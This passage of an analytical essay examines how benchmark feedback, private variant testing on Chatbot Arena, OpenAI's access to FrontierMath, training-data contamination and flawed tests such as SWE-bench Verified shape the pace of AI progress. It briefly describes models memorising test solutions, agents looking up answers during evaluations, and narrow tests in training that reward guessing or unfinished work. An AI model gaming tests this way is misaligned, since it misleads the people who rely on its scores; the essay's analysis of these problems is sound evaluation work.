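OpenAI has a similar internal measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives the company's perplexity measurements, which are loss on a different scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI scored 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. They calculate that loss on this set has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. As with the other trends, the speed-up alone doesn't show that measuring caused it.

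Small improvements are easier to detect with loss than with most benchmarks, because loss gives a graded result for every word in a held-out text, while a benchmark answer is usually marked only right or wrong. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team preferred loss and perplexity to task benchmarks as its core metrics. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't measure what a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows.

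Microsoft AI tracked its model's scores on public mathematics and programming benchmarks during reinforcement learning. One benchmark was the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. If the team used those scores to make decisions, AIME 2025 had become validation data. The finished model scored 97.0% on that edition and 94.5% on the 2026 edition. Each edition has 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem, and most of the skill evidently carried over to the 2026 problems.

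These accounts show that AI companies use scores to choose changes, but not how much time this saves. To measure that, a company would have to compare similar teams with and without the feedback, and none of these accounts includes this comparison.

### How far the contest results carry over

The finding about a developer's own scores probably applies to AI development too, but outside test builders still have little influence over large companies. If a builder stopped returning scores, a company with good internal tests would lose only one of its many sources of feedback. The loss would be greater for a small team that can't afford to build its own tests, or for any developer working on a skill that its own tests measure badly.

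The findings about standing are harder to apply to AI companies. Contestants compete for one prize before a fixed deadline, whereas an AI company that falls behind can still sell its current model and try to catch up with the next. Both differences should make a trailing company less likely to give up, and a leader has less reason to relax if a rival can overtake it at any time. This is a guess from the theory, because Hudja and colleagues did not test contests with shared prizes or no end date.

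In Lemus and Marshall's model, rivals' scores matter less when another attempt is cheap relative to the prize. For a large company, small experiments are cheap but full training runs are not. Knowing rivals' results might therefore have little effect on the company's daily research but more on whether it starts a full run.

A rival's success has spurred effort in at least one case. In late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He also told colleagues that an upcoming model was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations. It is unclear whether the code red increased total effort or only moved people from other projects.

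The example also shows that a company can learn its standing without a public leaderboard, by running private tests on rivals' models once they are released. These tests may be more useful than the published scores, which often hardly differ among the leaders. Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences in their headline scores were tiny and did not settle which one to use. Hiding a ranking of released models would therefore keep the public from seeing who is ahead, but the leading companies could still find out.

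## Unequal access to tests: Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

Some developers can test their models on a benchmark more often than their competitors can, collect more of its questions, or read answers that competitors can't see. This extra access may raise a company's score without improving its model, or it may help the company build a better one. The two best-documented cases are Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on models' responses, and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

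### How Chatbot Arena rates models

Each vote on Chatbot Arena settles a "battle" between two anonymous models. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that i beats j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model should beat an opponent rated 100 points lower about 64% of the time, and one rated 20 points lower about 53% of the time.

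The method assumes that the published votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. That assumption fails if a company tests many versions and publishes only the best result.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this was happening. They analysed about two million battles and counted the anonymous models on the site between January and March 2025. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Academic labs had tested none. Companies saw the results privately and could withdraw any variant without publishing its score. (Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site.)

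Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants of a model, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, so publishing only that one adds about 20 points without any improvement in the model. With ten variants the gain would be about 15 points, and with two about 6.

Noise of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about ±20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, objected that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins overlap. LMArena is right about the gap, but a company that can discard its lower score still benefits from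 it.

The two sides also disagree about how much a company can gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants added about 100 points, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 ratings is typically 2.25 standard deviations above average, so LMArena's figure implies noise of about 5 points. This is plausible for a model with thousands of votes, because quadrupling the votes halves the noise.

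Testing many variants can also help a company find a model that really is better. If the variants' true ratings and the measurement noise each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured rating out of 27 would be about 28 points above average, and about half of that lead would be real. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap probably too wide to be all luck. LMArena defends private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models.

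The part of a rating due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. About half of it is gone once a model has received as many votes after its release as before. However, people see the inflated rating at launch, when a new model gets the most attention.

Meta's Llama 4 had a different problem, because Meta had one version of its Maverick model rated on Chatbot Arena and released another. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The standard version that Meta released ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025). The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the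 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Prompts as training data

A company that runs its model on its own servers also collects data from the model's battles, since visitors' prompts pass through those servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could ask the site for only 20% of the data from their own battles.

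The large companies got more data partly because they had more variants on the site and partly because the site showed their models more often. One OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of all battles on its busiest day, whereas no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9%, which differs little from the paper's combined figure of 38.6% for open-weight and fully open-source models.

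These prompts can help a company prepare for future battles, since visitors often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the share of their fine-tuning data that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The researchers then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model.

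| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline relative gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show a gain of this size on the Arena. If human voters agreed with the AI judge, GPT-4o, the change would equal about 200 rating points, far more than a company could gain by luck from testing 27 variants.

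Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. MMLU is a weak test of this because it mostly measures exam knowledge, which a short period of training on chat prompts would be unlikely to change. The gain on ArenaHard carried over to prompts of the same kind, most of them presumably new to the model, so at least some of it was probably a narrow capability gain. But GPT-4o may also have given higher scores to a style of answer learned from Arena data. A more informative test would have people compare the three models on work they brought from outside the Arena.

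### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy". LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, did state in those rules that the ranking would include only models that outsiders can use. But LMArena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules were not clear about this.

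The operators have since tightened several rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they strengthened a filter that limits how often very common prompts count. The filter removes about 10% of all votes. Since September 2025, a model that a company has tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants its model ranked before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

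The operators did not adopt the paper's two strongest proposals, publishing every result and capping the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three. Companies can still test several variants, see the scores in private and receive visitors' conversations to help improve their models. Any developer may do this if the site has capacity, but a large company has more variants to test.

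The operators now also sell evaluations to AI companies. LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, which announced the service, says that leading labs use the site partly "to accelerate progress for everyone". This is advertising and doesn't measure the effect, but it shows that the operators expect their feedback to improve models as well as rank them.

### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

One company, OpenAI, had access to FrontierMath's questions and answers. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the final answer. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark.

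Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier models. That day, Epoch AI's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time, but did not say that OpenAI had access to the problems.

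Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was funding the benchmark, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open with them. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. That agreement did not cover using them as validation data, but Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

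Accounts of the holdout set, the part withheld from OpenAI, differed. Besiroglu first said that OpenAI had not seen it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then said that his team was still developing it and had not yet independently verified o3's score. Epoch AI officially stated that OpenAI would receive the set's 50 problems but not their solutions.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later gave exact numbers. The table shows them for the non-public problems, along with the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added later, is research mathematics.

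| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

OpenAI therefore has every question in Tiers 1–3 and lacks only 53 of the solutions, while Epoch AI withholds 20 Tier 4 problems completely. A developer could still use questions without solutions by paying mathematicians to solve them or, once its models are good enough, by running a model many times and taking the most common answer as probably correct.

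### Did access inflate the scores?

OpenAI's own scores were much higher than Epoch AI's. For o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let the model compute for longer, or the gap may come from the problems themselves, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch AI a later set of 290. None of these reasons involves training on the answers, but the comparison can't rule that out.

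The scores in the table are a better check. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised solutions, it should have scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It scored 10 points higher on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but 30 points lower in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. However, the samples are small, and the Tiers 1–3 results are consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

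The benchmark also had many wrong answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026. These made up 42% of the original 350, which included a few public examples. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores then rose across the board and the order of the models stayed broadly the same. This is mild evidence against memorisation, because a model that had learned the faulty answer key should have lost points when Epoch AI corrected it.

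OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the uncorrected version. If the new score covers all the private problems, GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI has never seen, so access to the answer key can't explain its score.

### Did access speed OpenAI up?

OpenAI may have gained from its access to the FrontierMath problems even if its scores are honest. If it used the problems to choose between training methods, and those methods made its models better at mathematics, scores would rise equally on the problems it had and the ones it didn't have.

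Critics of the arrangement, including some on AI safety forums, argue that this is the main danger. Machine learning researchers rely heavily on trying changes and keeping those that improve a score, and by late 2024 most mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to show which changes helped the best models. OpenAI could run FrontierMath whenever it liked, including on unfinished models, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished ones. The written solutions might also have helped OpenAI check automatic graders that score each step of a model's reasoning.

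Defenders reply that OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems, and that it could have set some aside as validation data or hired mathematicians to write more. One outside estimate put the cost of creating FrontierMath at $400,000 to $2 million, which is little for OpenAI, and Epoch AI had advertised for a project leader on a seven-month contract. On this view, access could have sped up progress by at most the time needed to make a substitute, perhaps a few months.

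The defenders may be too quick to assume that the same people would have worked for OpenAI. One contributor, who had guessed that an AI company was behind the project, drafted an email withdrawing but never sent it. Others might have refused OpenAI or asked for more money than they accepted from a nonprofit. A substitute would then have been slower and more expensive to build, but probably not by much, given how many mathematicians OpenAI could afford to approach.

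The critics' argument also depends on how good the models were. When the best ones solved 2% of the problems, a small experimental model would have scored about zero whatever its designers changed, so FrontierMath could not have guided that kind of research. Even a score of 25% on 290 problems has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone, enough to hide most small improvements. The wrong answers made the test even less informative. FrontierMath would have been most useful to OpenAI after o3, when its models were solving a moderate share of the problems, and McAleese's assurance does not cover those later models.

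Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is weak evidence on whether access to FrontierMath helped it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability and 166 on its general index, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, while Anthropic's Claude models have usually been weaker at mathematics than at other things. This fits the critics' account, but a company that commissions a mathematics benchmark probably works harder on mathematics anyway. The gap between Claude's mathematics and general scores had also narrowed to within a point by Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Anthropic had no access to FrontierMath like OpenAI's.

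OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter by showing how often the company ran FrontierMath during development, which decisions the results changed, and whether results from its other mathematics tests had supported the same decisions. If they had, the access saved no time. If FrontierMath revealed improvements that the other tests had missed, and these also helped on new problems, the critics would be right about the benefit. The remaining question would be how soon OpenAI could otherwise have had an equivalent test.

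Epoch AI has since adopted a different rule for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, developers can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI promises to grant it "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". This rule is fairer to OpenAI's competitors. But if the critics are right that such access speeds up research, giving it to every company that pays would speed up the field more than giving it to one.

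## Contamination: test questions as training material

OpenAI got FrontierMath's answers through a contract, but developers can pick up the answers to many public benchmarks by accident, because they train their models on much of the internet. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data.

Suppose a benchmark asks how many rolls a baker has left after baking 6 trays of 12 and selling 50. Training data can help a model answer this question in four ways, listed from most to least direct.

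| Training material | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | The baker's question, with the answer 22 | Contamination |
| A paraphrase | A florist has 6 buckets of 12 roses and sells 50 | Contamination |
| A new task of the same type | Other two-step word problems | Training on the test task |
| General practice of the skill | Arithmetic textbooks | Ordinary training |

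A model that only memorises 22 as the answer to a test question gains a point on the benchmark but doesn't get better at solving other problems. If it has learned arithmetic, it can also solve new problems. Between these extremes, the gain in capability depends on how much the training helps with problems outside the benchmark.

### How far the gains carry over

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured this by splitting benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on copies of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Some copies were exact, while others were "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem in different words. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and MBPP consists of short programming exercises. The table shows the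 change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +22 | +21 | −1 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +20 to +22 | +20 to +22 | 0 to +2 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +17 | +2 | −6 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +9 | +7 | +12 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises mostly improved the model's results on those same exercises. On MuSR, training on exact copies helped just as much with questions the model had never trained on, but not with the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization". The MBPP duplicates, by contrast, also improved results on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. On a third benchmark, which consists of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates gave little or no gain.

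The evidence that the gains were limited to MuSR is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test was too hard to show a modest improvement. Some of the gain on MuSR may also come from imitating Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model whose worked reasoning was included in the training examples.

A small dose was enough to raise scores. In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of questions from one half of MuSR. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the duplicates. (For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the version without duplicates got worse.)

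An improvement on new MuSR questions is a capability gain, but possibly a very narrow one. Whether a score gain counts as a capability gain depends on how broadly one reads "tasks of the same kind", which can mean more MuSR stories or reasoning problems in general. For the pace of AI development, it matters more whether a gain carries over to other benchmarks and real work than whether the training data contained test questions.

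### How test questions leak

The most obvious way for test questions to enter training data is through web crawls. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP exercise and of 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. Many of these are probably coincidences, since one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write. But the reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle benchmark. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error, which outsiders could find only because the data are public.

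Some answers are online before the benchmark exists. For example, a benchmark built from bugs in open-source software uses fixes that programmers published years earlier, along with their discussions and release notes. Other questions enter the training data indirectly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that developers can train on datasets that are derived from a benchmark but contain no exact match to its text.

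Server logs can also expose questions. Researchers at Scale AI faced this risk when they sent a private mathematics test to commercial models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong.

An AI agent with internet access may also look up an answer during the test. This inflates the score just as contamination does, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because nothing enters the training data. The coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) therefore searched tool calls for signs that the models had looked up solutions.

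Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by searching for matching text, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters. This catches exact copies but not paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied such filters to the duplicates they found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

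### Rebuilt tests

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can check for contamination by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and comparing the model's scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired human writers to produce 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People under time pressure also solved about as many problems from each set.

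Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models did well because they could solve the problems, not because their developers had filtered the training data better. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral probably hadn't cleaned the data for that model alone.

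In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) found larger gaps when they created a new version of part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of the 20 models they tested scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher, although GPT models had shown almost no gap on GSM8K. The type of question may explain the difference, because learning to solve one arithmetic problem helps a model solve others, while learning the truth about one misconception helps little with another.

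A rebuilt test is reliable only if its questions closely match the originals, and as with ImageNet, the new ones may be slightly harder. Haimes and colleagues checked difficulty with models that predate TruthfulQA, but with margins of error as wide as 8 points, they could have missed a modest difference. A gap between scores on the two tests also doesn't show whether a developer trained on the public questions or tuned its model against the public scores.

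Rebuilt tests can miss the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues measured. After training on exact copies of half of MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. Someone who compared only these scores would conclude that the model was uncontaminated, although training on test questions had raised both by more than 20 points.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Another method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. As a crude example, GPT-4 succeeded on old Codeforces problems but not on recent ones. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) was among the first systematic studies of such differences. The comparison needs no access to training data, but scores may also fall because newer questions are harder or cover events the model has never read about.

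It is also a mistake to take a steady score across the training cutoff as proof that a model is uncontaminated. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, found that whether scores drop after the cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. Scores on questions generated by a language model did not drop, even when the source papers were provably in the training data. Scores on LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems by date, had shown a clear drop, but it disappeared once a language model rewrote the problems.

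*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a related comparison that doesn't rely on dates. Researchers found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% on HumanEval and MBPP between problems that closely resembled the training data and those that resembled it least. Contamination may not explain all of this difference, because familiar problems also tend to be easy. Spiesberger and colleagues found more duplicates for the easier Codeforces problems.

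### SWE-bench Verified

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reproducing the answer from memory. Such evidence was one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. The benchmark gives a model a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project, along with the code from before the request was resolved. The model changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500.

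OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, or 27.6%. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

Of the audited problems, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details the problem never specified. One test, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem hadn't requested. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

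The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to have faults. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Flawed tests also favour models that have memorised the original fix. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in its description. GPT-5.2 added the parameter after correctly identifying the software release in which it had appeared. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. These account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the 31 solutions rather than memorised them.

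To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had itself revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix from the identification number alone.

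OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

The February post gave examples of memorisation but did not estimate how common it was. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) did so by giving each model only a problem's identification number and a few facts about the issue, then asking what it remembered. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and reproduced actual code from the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence, because the 65% figure also counts problems where a model only named the right file or described the repair, which someone who knows the project well might guess.

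A model that can recall a solution may still have been able to solve the problem without it. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure during training therefore goes beyond what its audit measured. Tests of recall can also miss contamination, since a model may remember the idea behind a fix but not the wording. The SWE Atlas researchers compared models' successful solutions with the reference solutions to their own benchmark. On test-writing tasks, the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. This is evidence against copying, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out contamination.

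Developers still publish scores that they know are affected by contamination. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 included a note about signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and that Anthropic's screening for Claude Opus 4.7 flagged problems in three benchmarks of this type.

### Training on the test task

Scores can mislead even if no test question has leaked, because some developers give their models more practice at the type of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Around November 2023, developers had begun to report practices such as adding instructions and answers to pretraining data. To see how much better the newer models were for the same amount of computing, the researchers fitted the equation

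A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal pretraining compute. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The practice didn't make all models equal, since models trained with more computing power still scored higher.

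They also tested whether the newer models knew more or were just better at multiple choice. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally require a model to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The newer models had no clear lead on these until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. This suggests the newer models had become better at choosing between options rather than more knowledgeable.

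Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. It cut the apparent improvement since November 2023 in scores for the same amount of computing to about a sixth. This result concerns efficiency, not overall AI progress. The models are old and mostly small by current standards, though the researchers found similar effects in 36 chat and instruction-tuned models.

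The mathematics result is harder to dismiss as test preparation. The GSM1k results suggest that a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of problems may be better at school mathematics. The newer models' lead on GSM8K could then be a real capability gain, but one that an older model could match with a little extra training.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend that evaluators routinely give every model the same practice training before testing it. This requires suitable practice data and extra computing. Outside evaluators also need a way to train the models, which companies often don't offer for their best models.

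### Keeping methods that don't work

Contamination can slow research by leading developers to choose the wrong methods. Suppose a team compares two filters for web text. One removes junk and improves models by 2 points on fresh tasks. The other does nothing useful but lets through more near-copies of benchmark questions. If the near-copies raise the benchmark score by 10 points, as they did for MuSR, the team will choose the second filter.

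Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that something similar has happened with real pretraining data. Researchers often call a dataset "high quality" because models trained on it do well on benchmarks, but it may just contain more material that resembles the tests. The best dataset in one competition, for example, came from a filter that used a popular set of instructions and answers as its example of good text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 also chose their mix of training data partly based on benchmark results.

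The opposite error is also possible. The Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K at any size, so a team could have concluded that making them larger was pointless. After all the models received the same training for the test tasks, Pythia's scores rose with compute at about the same rate as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, acknowledges that flawed tests can affect research priorities. No one knows how much time developers have lost this way. Companies that check changes against their own unpublished text or code probably lose less time than small teams that rely on public benchmarks.

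### Benchmarks as training environments

Public tasks can also speed up research by giving models something to practise on. A SWE-bench problem includes a task, code to work on and tests that can score each attempt, which is what reinforcement learning needs. Developers can make new problems from other projects in the same way instead of using the benchmark's own. SWE-Gym provides 2,438 such training tasks (*MemGym*, 2026), almost five times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

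Newer benchmarks can also be used for training. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent can run a finished program but not read its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning because their many automatic checks can reward partial progress. Vetto also argues that a model which saw the original code in training may still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. The argument is plausible, but Vetto has an interest in making it because it produces tasks of this kind.

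Training tasks made to resemble a benchmark may also copy parts of it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Such a check can find copied questions, but it can't show how far skills learned in training carry over.

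*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, is designed to measure how well an agent learns from training tasks. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same business. The training tasks teach separate rules, which the test tasks combine in new ways. No training task shows the whole procedure, because an agent could then pass the test by reusing a template. The two sets still share rules, since otherwise a failure would not show that the agent was unable to learn.

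There is much less evidence on transfer from reinforcement learning environments than from ordinary practice questions. The results suggest that gains carry over to tasks with a similar format and the same kind of answer, as they did from MBPP to HumanEval, but they may not extend much beyond such tasks. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment is consistent with this limit, though those tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

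Faulty tests limit the benefit as well. In training, tests as narrow as some in SWE-bench Verified reward a model for guessing hidden names, and tests that check too little reward it for unfinished work. In both cases the training score can rise without the model becoming more useful to a programmer.

When the tests are sound, these environments probably produce real gains in programming. It is less clear how much of that progress developers owe to public benchmarks. A large company could have built similar environments from open-source projects without SWE-bench, so the benchmark may have saved it only the time to think of the idea and get the software running. Ready-made tasks could save a small team much more time.

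## Saturation and the demand for harder tests

A public benchmark can also stop being useful when models become too good at it. Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line, is a clear example. The table shows scores on an older and a newer version, taken from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), in which Cognition, the company behind the AI programmer Devin, announced its own coding model.

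| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 89.9% | 57.9% |
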